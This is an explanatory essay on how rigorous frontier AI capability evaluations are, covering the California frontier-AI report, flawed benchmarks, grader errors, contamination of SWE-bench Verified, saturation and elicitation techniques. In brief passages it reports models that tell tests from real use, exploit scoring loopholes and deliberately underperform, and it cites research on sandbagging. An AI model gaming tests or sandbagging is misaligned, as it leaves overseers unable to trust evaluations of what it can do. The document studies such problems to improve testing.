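# How Rigorous Are Capability Evaluations of Frontier AI? Eliciting Abilities, Testing Them and Predicting Real-World Performance

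## What capability evaluations are and how the California report judged them

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, such as repair a broken program, answer a graduate-level chemistry question, or find a software flaw that would let an intruder in. Other tests measure how a model tends to behave, such as whether it flatters its users. Capability evaluations matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because even their developers often cannot predict which abilities they will have.

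The most familiar kind of evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that people use to compare models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, give examples ranging from multiple-choice questions to software engineering problems and office work in simulated workplaces. In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries and adapt their attacks to the model. This can reveal things that no fixed set of tasks would, though researchers have questioned whether the results are reproducible. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without a model.

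Developers test their own models, usually before release and with better access than anyone else has. Government bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute and a US counterpart, have also tested models before their release. Independent groups, including university teams and organisations such as METR and Epoch AI, run evaluations too, but they often have to rely on whatever access a company grants them.

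Companies and governments rely partly on the results of capability evaluations when they decide whether to release a model, and most of the large developers' published safety policies tie extra safeguards to what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Nobody had shown that the models would give such help, but the tests were not good enough to settle the question.

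### One evaluation from start to finish

Elicitation means getting a model to show its abilities, through prompts, tools, extra computing or further training. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in many steps. Testers usually measure the computing a model uses in tokens, the units of text it reads and writes, each roughly a short word or part of a word. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what one wants to know, as a driving test is for safe driving.

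Suppose a company is about to release a model, and its safety team wants to test the claim that the model cannot break into ordinary business software without expert help. The team builds fifty tasks, each a working copy of a program with one known security flaw and a secret code hidden behind it. For elicitation, engineers give the model a scaffold with a command line and a notes file, and they tune the instructions on ten practice tasks that don't count toward the score. They set a limit of two million tokens per task. Scoring is automatic, and the model passes a task if it prints the secret code. It passes 27 of the 50. The team then checks the transcripts (the full records of what the model wrote and did) and finds that in four of the passes the model took the code from a log file that somebody forgot to delete, and in six of the failures it refused to try. The team removes the four passes,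 which leaves 23, and reruns the six refused tasks on a version of the model trained not to refuse. That version passes five of them, which brings the count to 28. Next the team has to infer what the result means for real use. A real company has alarms, staff who respond to them, and perhaps no flaw to find, so passing 28 of 50 tasks does not mean the model has a 56% chance of breaking into a real system. Company policy is that a model that passes more than half of these tasks ships only with monitoring and restricted access, so the company releases this one with both.

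If the team had stopped after removing the four tainted passes, the count would have been 23 and the same model would have been released without restrictions. A smaller token budget or a less effective scaffold could have had the same effect. Because the score depends on both the model and how it was tested, a percentage in a company's announcement is hard to interpret without details of the testing.

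It also means that a success is stronger evidence than a failure. A model that does something under fair conditions can do it, but one that fails may have failed because the testers asked badly. Before a release, a company usually wants to establish that its model lacks dangerous abilities. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Bengio also led, says this is very hard because results depend so much on the choice of examples and on how the tester puts the question.

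### Where the California report came from

The California report grew out of Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of Senate Bill 1047 on 29 September 2024. According to the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), the bill would have required developers of large AI models to adopt safeguards and policies to prevent catastrophic harm. It would also have created a state body, the Board of Frontier Models.

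Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Newsom's main complaint was that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of large systems, without considering whether a system worked in a high-risk setting. His second objection, which matters more here, was that the public should not have to settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", as quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. In other words, lawmakers should first find out what the models could do and how they were likely to develop.

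He gave that job to Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Orrick's *California Gov. Newsom Vetoes Controversial Frontier AI Bill* (2024) names all three and describes their task as advising the legislature. Fortune (2024) noted that Li had loudly opposed the bill and had written in the magazine that it would harm American innovation.

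The three led a larger working group, which put out a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and published the final text on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had two lead writers, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment. Despite Li's involvement, the report does not play down the risks, and it concludes that the evidence for some of the gravest had grown since the veto. It recommends more transparency and more outside testing but takes no position on any bill.

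### What the working group found wrong

The diagnosis itself is short: one paragraph on current capabilities and a sentence just after it. Bommasani and colleagues make four complaints there.

- Evaluators have only "a limited set of techniques for eliciting capabilities".
- There are "no common standards for measuring how AI augments human capabilities".
- Current techniques are "nascent and ad hoc", and lack the scientific rigour that people expect in fields with longer experience.
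- Standard measures, such as multiple-choice exams written for humans, "may serve as a poor proxy" for what models can do where people actually use them.

In a related remark in the introduction, the group cites "the lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation" as a reason for policymakers to accept a wider range of evidence, including simulations and the history of other industries. Medicine can insist on randomised trials, the group argues, but AI has no evidence that solid. Much of the report consists of history, on tobacco, energy and the early internet.

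Two of the four complaints come from the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*. The sentence about common standards appears there almost word for word, in a list of gaps in the evidence. The international report also explains, though the California report does not, that people do run tests of uplift but often keep the details confidential when the tests concern chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Its version of the warning about exams concerns multiple-choice benchmarks, which may fail to measure abilities in the contexts "most relevant to their risks", for example when a person uses the model as an aid. The California report makes a broader claim about contexts of use in general, which applies to a law firm choosing software as well as a regulator worried about pathogens.

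The complaint about elicitation seems to be the working group's own, and it is the least supported of the report's complaints, with no citation. The nearest passage in the international report makes the milder point that proper investment in elicitation makes assessments more reliable. The same chapter describes a review of 16 methods for improving a model after its main training. Those methods mostly used less than 1% of the computing that the main training used, and they improved performance about as much as five times more training would have. With 16 methods in one review, the set of techniques is not obviously limited. The shortage may be less in the techniques than in the time and skill that testers put into using them, though the California report does not make that distinction.

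The California report cites the same source (reference 137) for its complaint about rigour and for the remark in the introduction. The source is *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers at several AI companies and universities. It sets out what a science of evaluation would need: theories about its subject that yield testable hypotheses, instruments whose results are consistent and hold outside the test setting, and ways to improve those instruments over time. Benchmarks now tend to be built quickly instead, in the expectation that they will be much less useful within months.

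Most of the argument is by analogy with older fields. Car safety first focused on driver errors, then on how well a car protects its occupants in a crash, and in Europe later on pedestrians and cyclists too, so the definition of a safe car changed as people learned. Drug regulators test in stages before approval and keep collecting reports of harm afterward. Such reports helped to reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and a changed dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17. Part of the argument also concerns institutions and money. In 2022, one run of HELM, a Stanford benchmarking project, on 30 models required $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and 20,000 hours of chip time for the open ones, even though two companies waived their charges. Older language benchmarks took at most a few hours on a laptop.

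Weidinger and colleagues propose a programme for the field and do not try to measure how inaccurate existing evaluations are. They do cite a count showing that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with the system, and fewer than 10% considered the wider context. The count is old now, but it makes the word "nascent" more concrete. It is also relevant to the complaint about proxies, because a test without users provides little evidence about real use.

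The verdicts also come from overlapping groups of people. Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report, a co-author of the paper it cites for rigour and a contributor to both international reports. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Angelina Wang worked on both the California report and the paper. Singer joined the writing group for the 2026 international report. None of this is improper, and nominees from some 30 countries reviewed the international reports, but the overlap makes agreement among the four documents weaker evidence than four independent verdicts would be.

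To show that risks had grown since the veto, Bommasani and colleagues rely in the California report on the kind of evidence they had just called immature. They cite the companies' own test results and the finding that OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists, which comes from a question-and-answer benchmark similar to the exams they warn about. This isn't quite a contradiction, because weak evidence can justify caution. Anthropic reasoned that way in May 2025 when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. But alarming results from weak methods ought to be discounted as much as reassuring ones.

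### What has changed since

Some of what the California report borrowed is now out of date. Its list of things models could not do came from the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*: useful household work with robots, consistent avoidance of false statements, and long independent projects "such as multi-day programming or research". In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues kept all three on their own list and added mathematics that needs novel insight. Their evidence was published before December 2025, when the best models could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person about half an hour. If the trend held, they expected models to complete well-specified tasks that take a person several days by 2030.

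Progress was faster than that. By December 2026, the strongest public models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The entry on novel mathematics is also out of date, but the one on false statements is still accurate.

The complaints about testing have held up better. Results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". They trace it to three weaknesses. First, many benchmarks fail to measure the ability they are meant to measure, for instance because a model can reach the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut. Second, a model that scores well can still behave badly in use. In one study, models that researchers had trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe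 medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Third, testers cannot anticipate every way in which a system will fail once millions of people use it. Bengio and colleagues are no more optimistic about two of the California report's other complaints. Performance still depends heavily on the examples and the prompt, and they call the evidence on how AI augments people inconclusive.

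Test scores can overstate or understate what a model can do in practice. Bengio and colleagues find that tests tend to overstate how useful a model is, since real work has interruptions, unclear instructions and standards of quality that a benchmark leaves out. With dangerous capabilities, they worry more that tests will miss something. Models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the scoring, and some have deliberately underperformed in experiments. A buyer would therefore do well to adjust a score downward, while a safety team may have to assume that the model is more capable than its score suggests.

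## Deciding what to measure and writing the test

Before any model takes a test, the people who write it determine much of what its score can show. They choose, roughly in this order, the decision the result will inform, the claim it has to support, the ability the claim is about, the tasks that stand in for that ability, the answer key, the grader, and the people whose scores will be the comparison. Each choice can slightly widen the gap between what the test measures and what people wanted to know.

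Companies and governments worry about whether a model could help a novice troubleshoot a laboratory procedure. A harmless procedure, gel electrophoresis, can show how to turn that question into a test. In this procedure, which is common in school laboratories, an electric current pulls fragments of DNA through a slab of jelly, and short fragments travel further than long ones. A student might extract DNA from a strawberry, run the gel, stain it and see nothing.

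### The decision and the claim

Suppose a company has to decide whether to give everyone its model's full help with biology, or only customers whose identity it has checked. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three ways to use test results to make such a decision. The developer can show that the new model scores consistently lower than an older one already judged safe. It can show that the model lacks a skill that experts regard as a bottleneck for novices, such as practical laboratory technique. Or it can have novices act out a large part of the threat, with and without the model.

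The blank gel belongs to the bottleneck route. To release the model to everyone, the company needs to show that the model does not help novices find out why a procedure failed. This negative claim is harder to establish than the positive one, because a model can fail a test for reasons other than a lack of ability.

Ruling an ability out also takes harder tests. A frontier model will probably pass an easy quiz on laboratory technique whether or not it can help anyone in a lab, so the company learns little from a pass. A model that lacks the ability may still pass unless the test demands all of it. The test has to be hard in the ways that the real task is hard, because a model that fails a question most professors would fail may still be able to help a student whose gel has come out blank. It also has to cover a wide range of tasks, because a model could be hopeless with gels and excellent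 with yeast cultures. If the model passes such a test, the Frontier Model Forum advises adding safeguards as a precaution or moving on to a more realistic and more expensive assessment.

### From the ability to the tasks

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its authors say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe a trait like shyness directly, so they use questionnaires to measure it indirectly.

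"Troubleshooting" covers several abilities. The student may have forgotten the stain, connected the electrodes the wrong way round so that the DNA ran backwards out of the gel, or filled the tank with plain water instead of the salt solution that carries the current. Or there may never have been any DNA in the tube. A good helper thinks of all these causes, then asks whether the reference sample in the next lane is visible. If it is, the stain and the current are fine and the problem is in the strawberry extract. The helper then has to explain the next step so that a beginner will do it properly.

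A workable definition might be that, given a beginner's own description of a failed result, the model identifies the cause or gives a check that would find it, in steps the beginner can follow. This leaves out a lot, including the beginner's unsteady hands and the chance that an experienced person walking past would notice that the power supply is off.

The easiest way to get tasks is to take a published protocol (the written recipe for a laboratory procedure), change one step, and ask the model to find the change. Ivanov's BioLP-bench (2024) works this way, according to the survey of laboratory tests in *K-Bench* (2026). For the gel, the altered protocol might call for filling the tank with distilled water. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) points out that a model's success at finding such errors is not direct evidence that it can help someone troubleshoot a failed experiment.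 It does show that the model can recognise errors in a written procedure, and Batalis accepts that the two abilities may overlap.

In the student's case, the written protocol is correct and the mistake is in something the student did, probably without noticing, and therefore won't mention. The model has to infer the cause from a symptom, whereas in the test the mistake is in the text and the model only has to recognize it. If the test uses a published protocol, the model may be able to do that because it has memorized the original.

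OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench comes closer to real troubleshooting. According to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), scientists with PhDs wrote down 52 protocols that they had used themselves and that were not available online. For each protocol they wrote three questions, each of which introduces a realistic mistake and describes the failed result. The model therefore starts from a failed result, and it can't have memorised the protocol. But experts wrote the descriptions, and they know which details matter. A real student is more likely to type "my gel is blank, what did I do wrong?" and leave the model to ask for the details.

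Tasks can also come from real laboratory work. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) derives 149 tasks from changes that scientists made to published protocols during experiments. The best of nine models, Claude Opus 5, scored 59.2%, and the others scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. These tasks are more realistic than planted errors, but they measure a different, though related, ability. A professional adapting a protocol to a new experiment has a different problem from a beginner whose experiment has just failed, so a low score would do little to support the company's negative claim.

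Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, describe how the UK's AI Security Institute writes open-ended questions. They advise test writers to consider who would ask the question and to include misconceptions that person might have. They say that questions often come out "exam-like" instead. By that advice, the gel item should probably include a mistaken theory from the student, such as that strawberries have no DNA.

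### The answer key, the grader and the human baseline

The test writer next needs an answer key, and a blank gel has at least four plausible causes. If the key lists only swapped electrodes, graders will mark the other sensible answers wrong. The writer could add facts until only one cause remains, such as that the reference sample doesn't show up either, the stain was fresh, and the tank held the right solution. This makes the item easy to mark, but it gives the model observations that a good troubleshooter would have asked for. Alternatively, the writer could leave the question open and give credit for any answer that covers the likely causes and proposes a check to distinguish them. This tests more of the ability but requires a grader that can use judgment.

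Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen prefer open questions, and they write marking guidance that defines correct, partly correct and incorrect answers. They usually have people or AI systems attempt the questions over two or three rounds, and revise both the question and its guidance whenever an answer is hard to grade.

A language model does most of the grading because experts are too expensive to mark everything. For each new AI system, experts typically grade 50 of its answers on each test, and the team compares their marks with the automatic ones. Agreement is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The team's finished tests typically reach 0.75 to 0.90. The team has to repeat this check because a grader that is accurate on a weak model's answers may misjudge a stronger one's. Even a perfect grader assesses only the text, so it gives full marks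 to correct advice that a beginner would misread.

The last step is to measure a human baseline, the score that people get on the same test. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI recruited 12 experts with PhDs and used the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold. In August 2025, every model OpenAI tested scored below it. This offers limited reassurance, partly because the 80th percentile of 12 people depends on the scores of one or two of them. More importantly, most of the experts also scored below the threshold, so a model could do the same and still know far more than a novice. For a claim about helping novices, the useful baseline is the score of novices with a search engine.

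Pay also affects how people answer. When Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen paid a fee per answer plus a bonus for correct ones, some people gave short, wrong answers to hard questions and moved on. Wei and colleagues' 2025 review of human baselines found small samples of whoever was available, different questions for people and models, and no estimates of uncertainty, according to the summary in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026). *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, would have developers state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they could use. Readers could then at least tell whether "expert level" refers to a dozen specialists given a week or a few graduate students without internet access.

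### What 445 benchmarks did

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest check of how carefully test writers take these steps. It started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a small language model screened out papers that were clearly off the subject, which left 522. Twenty-nine experts reviewed those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark, or substantially changed an old one, and reported how language models performed on it.

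One expert then answered a standard set of questions about how each paper defined the ability, where its tasks came from, how it scored them, and what it claimed. The team reviewed 46 randomly chosen papers twice. Agreement between the two reviews was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so the percentages are approximate.

Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 12.3% took all their items from whatever data was readily available and another 27.0% took some of them that way. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A benchmark built from its questions therefore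 can't predict how well a model will do harder arithmetic.

Most of the benchmarks (81.3%) scored at least some answers by whether they matched the key exactly. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 32.4% had a human baseline. About half (53.4%) came with some evidence that they measured what they were supposed to.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

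- Define the ability.
- Measure that ability and nothing else.
- Choose items that represent the whole range of tasks.
- Admit the limits of any reused data.
- Prepare for test questions to leak into training data.
- Compare models statistically.
- Study the errors.
- Explain why the test is valid.

They try the list on GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, and it does fairly well. Its creators wrote new questions and had people check them. But the problems require reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning, and the creators published no analysis of errors. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can solve school word problems, but weaker evidence of "logical reasoning".

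The review has two limits for readers interested in dangerous capabilities. It covers papers at academic conferences, so it misses the tests that companies build and run internally. It also counts research practices rather than errors, and a paper can omit any discussion of validity and still present a good test. Finding out how wrong the scores are requires marking the answers again, question by question.

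### Multiple-choice formats

Batalis shows the trouble with multiple choice by asking readers to name the capital of Laos, then offering London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Many people who can't answer the open question will get the multiple-choice version right. The gel question has the same weakness. If the options are swapped electrodes, an unripe strawberry, a cold classroom and the wrong colour of gloves, a model can find the answer by ruling out the silly ones, which a student at the bench can't do without a list of options.

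The effect on scores may be large. *LABBench2* (2026), a revision of the biology benchmark LAB-Bench, replaced multiple-choice answers with written ones and made the tasks more realistic, so that the model might have to find a document or open a file. Accuracy fell by 26 to 46 percentage points, depending on the model. It is unclear how much of the drop came from the answer format, because the tasks changed at the same time. Still, a company that relied on the old scores would have overestimated how useful its model was as a laboratory assistant.

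### Wrong answer keys and unreliable graders

Other faults lower a model's score. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) were puzzled that models that had helped settle open problems in mathematics did badly on physics benchmarks. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, they assembled a team of physicists, mostly from Yale, and reviewed text-only questions with a definite final answer from six of the benchmarks.

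For four of the benchmarks, the physicists reviewed questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in a separate run, where it had one attempt at some questions and up to five at others. Of 250 such failures, they attributed 143 to a faulty question or answer key, 95 to a grader that had rejected a correct answer, and 12 to the model. For the other two benchmarks, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, they reviewed every question within their expertise, whether or not the model had passed it, and repaired the faulty ones where they could.

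The scores below are for GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged over four attempts (five for the original CritPt score). "HLE-Physics" is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by specialists.

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Score before | Score after | Faulty question or key | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% | 13 | 40 | 3 |
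| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% | 21 | unknown | 5 |

Some of the faults are easy to see. One HLE-Physics question asks for the ratio of two quantities that can't be negative, but the answer key gives minus the square root of two. The key's author did the algebra correctly but made a mistake in the final line. A PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron took to reach a detector and offers three times to choose from, but gives no distance, speed or other data. The model answered that the time couldn't be determined, and got no marks. Other faults need a specialist to spot. A CritPt question about a magnetic material doesn't specify which of two common conventions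 to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four.

The grader errors come mainly from programs that apply fixed rules. PHYBench's grader counts the edits needed to turn the model's formula into the one in the answer key. When the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the key had √6P/18, the grader awarded zero, although the two expressions are equal. On PRISM-Physics, which also grades by rule, failure to recognize equal expressions was the most common reason for a rejection.

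These results deserve some caution. On the first four benchmarks in the table, the physicists reviewed only answers that the original graders had rejected, so they couldn't have found wrong answers that the graders had accepted. They then removed the faulty questions, all of which the model had just failed. In the HLE-Physics run, for instance, the model had solved 104 of the 202 questions. Removing 86 of the questions it failed leaves those 104 and 12 others, so a much higher score on the remaining set is close to guaranteed. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the scores before and after are on different sets of questions.

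The reviewers also disagreed on 56 of the 196 questions that two of them saw, although in 34 cases they disagreed about whether the question or the grader was at fault. For CritPt, the team had no access to the official answers and derived its own, sometimes with help from AI tools, which could make the same mistakes as the model.

*SciCode-Verified* avoids the worst of this by comparing the same models' scores on the original and corrected versions of the same problems. SciCode is a benchmark of scientific research problems that models solve by writing working code. On the public leaderboard, the best models of 2026 had all scored just below 60%, and one flagship tied with its predecessor. Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) checked every test problem, dropped one that had no definite answer, and corrected the other 64. They then ran twelve models on both versions of those 64 problems, using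 the same software. Accuracy on individual steps rose from 45–60% to 84–98%, and accuracy on whole problems rose from 9–27% to 69–92%.

Each problem has several steps, and a model gets credit for the problem only if it passes all of them, so a fault in one step can deny it credit for the whole problem. Faults that rejected correct answers affected 54% of the steps and 58 of the 64 problems. Most of these faults took knowledge of physics or mathematics to recognise, which helps to explain why the benchmark had been in wide use for two years without anyone fixing them.

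The order of the models also changed, with Seed 2.1 Pro falling from first to sixth on whole problems. Most of the figures come from single runs, so small differences in rank may be luck, but the old table would have been little help to a buyer choosing a model.

Of the 262 faults that Hu and colleagues corrected, 192 caused correct answers to fail, only 8 let wrong answers through, and the rest made no difference to scores. Faults that fail correct answers make a model look less capable than it is, which is the worse error when a company wants to show that its model is harmless. If the answer key for the gel test lists only one of four causes, a model that would help the student a great deal may score 30%, and a safety team could take that as evidence that the model lacks the ability.

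### Contamination, and the case of SWE-bench Verified

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid when questions come from public sources, and it usually raises scores. For example, models scored significantly lower on new problems similar to GSM8K's than on GSM8K itself.

SWE-bench Verified had both contamination and faulty grading. OpenAI published it in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems and kept 500. Each problem is a real bug report from an open-source project. The model reads the report and changes the code, and a set of hidden tests, taken from the project's own repair, decides whether the change works. For more than a year nearly every major developer quoted its score. (Whether code that passes such tests is good enough to use is a separate matter.)

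OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, explains why the company stopped reporting the score. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% the tests were too narrow and required details missing from the problem description, such as a function called "get_annotation" in one case. In another 18.8% the tests were too wide and checked for things outside the task. For example, one problem described a single bug, but its tests covered three that the project had fixed at once. Another 5.1% had other faults.

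The 59.4% applies only to the problems that o3 had trouble with, not to the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. A model that had never seen the answers would score about 84% if it failed all of those and solved the rest. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so a better model had hardly any room to score higher.

Some models had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a parameter that the problem description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question three models from different companies over up to 15 turns to see what they remembered. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited details of one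 fix, including line numbers, when given only the problem's ID. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have leaked them, but OpenAI used another model to check for this and people reviewed the worst cases.

SWE-bench Verified's tests lowered scores and contamination raised them, but the two effects don't usefully cancel out, because a model that remembers the function name passes where a better programmer fails. OpenAI is one of the companies on the leaderboard, but Epoch AI shares its verdict, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

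OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken too. A review led by AI agents flagged 200 tasks, and engineers flagged 249. Many of the faults are familiar, but some tests check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution can pass. The engineers judged this to be the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

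The overall scores also suggest that some tests were too strict and others too lenient. Models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, solving every sound task would contribute only 70 percentage points, so models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes presumably came from lenient tests, and others from lucky guesses or memory.

Test writers can reduce contamination by keeping some items private, password-protecting the ones they publish, or adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the file and remove it from their training data. For the gel test, the best protection is probably TroubleshootingBench's method of using procedures that nobody has put online. The model may still have read about blank gels in general, but the test shouldn't try to rule that out, because a real student would benefit from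 the same knowledge.

### Saturation

A test is saturated when the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. A perfect score is good evidence that the model has the tested ability, but it can't show whether the next model is stronger or support any claim that the model lacks a more serious version of the ability.

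In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error, which is roughly the gap that luck in the choice of questions could produce. Their saturation index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the result of that division. The index is close to 1 when the top scores are bunched together and close to 0 when they are far apart. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, with an index of 0.7 or more.

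The "nearly half" figure depends quite heavily on one choice in the formula, though. To stop the largest benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. On a test of 400 questions where the best model scores 92% and the fifth best 90%, counting 20 questions gives a standard error of about 9 points and an index of 0.95, which is very high. Counting all 400 gives a standard error of about 2 points and an index of 0.38, which is moderate. The ranking of the benchmarks hardly changes between the two methods, but only 18% of them stay in the same category. The comparisons between benchmarks therefore seem safer to trust than the "nearly half" figure.

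In those comparisons, benchmarks with more questions lasted longer and older ones tended to do worse, though the effect of age was modest. Surprisingly, benchmarks with open-ended questions did not last noticeably longer than multiple-choice ones. Benchmarks with private test sets did not last noticeably longer than public ones either, but the sample had only four of them, too few to conclude that secrecy doesn't help. Benchmarks written by experts did seem to last longer than others of the same age.

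The index can't distinguish models that have mastered a task from models that are stuck for some other reason. Akhtar and colleagues call the second case stagnation and warn that faults in the benchmark can cause it. On SciCode, for example, the leading models had bunched up near 60%, which looked like a limit on what models could do, but most of that apparent limit disappeared once Hu and colleagues had corrected the questions. When scores level off well below 100%, it's worth having an expert read a few dozen of the failures before concluding that the models have stopped improving.

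If the company's model gets 97% on the gel questions, the company would do better to treat the ability as present and restrict access, unless a trial with real novices shows that the model's good answers don't help them at the bench. Writing harder questions would add little, because the student's blank gel would be no harder to explain and failing those questions would be little evidence about whether the model helps beginners.

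## Getting a model to show what it can do

A model that gets 97% on the gel questions clearly has the ability, but if it gets 30%, it may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to bring it out. OpenAI saw an extreme case in 2025 with gpt-oss, a model anyone can download. On one set of written-answer questions about biological risk, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training, partly to stop the refusals, it scored higher than human experts, according to Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

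*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers to a representative set of inputs. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would get it to give such answers, where "reasonable" means that the prompt doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate like a professional, but couldn't include a French–English dictionary.

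To rule out an ability, testers would have to show that no untried prompt could elicit it, so the abilities a model has shown are only a lower bound on what it can do, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) puts it. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score testers got and the score they could have got with better elicitation. Nobody can measure it exactly because the best possible score is unknown, but testers can try harder and see how much the score changes.

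### The techniques, from cheapest to dearest

**Prompts and worked examples.** The tester rewrites the instructions, asks the model to reason step by step, or puts a few solved problems before the question. Every tester can do this, since it requires only sending text and reading the reply. But different models respond to different prompts, and a tester can't know that no better prompt exists. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that tried sixteen system prompts (standing instructions) on several models. Some of the prompts were deliberately irrelevant, such as Bible verses, and some of these also raised scores.

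Worked examples can also expose a model to the test tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) relays a finding that some of the worked examples in an official set-up for τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, overlap with the test tasks, at least in the airline part. A high score with that set-up may come from copying the examples.

**Tools.** Software gives the model a list of tools it can use, such as a calculator, a command line or a web browser. The model writes a request, and the software carries it out and returns the result as text. The tester needs a sandbox, a sealed-off computer where the model can't do damage. Tools help most when a model lacks a fact or can't do a long calculation reliably. A browser can spoil a test if the model uses it to find the answers, so a network of nine countries and the European Union advises in its guidance that testers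 switch off internet access unless the task needs it.

**Scaffolds.** In the simplest scaffold, the model thinks, uses a tool, reads the result and repeats. Others make it write a plan first or check its own work. Outside testers can build all of these without access to the model's internals, but tuning them takes time. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks on scaffolds for two of the models in its study of long tasks and less on the others.

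Starace ran five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 139 questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Each model tried the questions with three scaffolds: the simple loop, a version that planned everything before acting, and one with separate planner, actor and rater roles. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Opus's accuracy by 28 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by 6. Among Anthropic's three models, the strongest gained the most from a better scaffold on these questions, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold.

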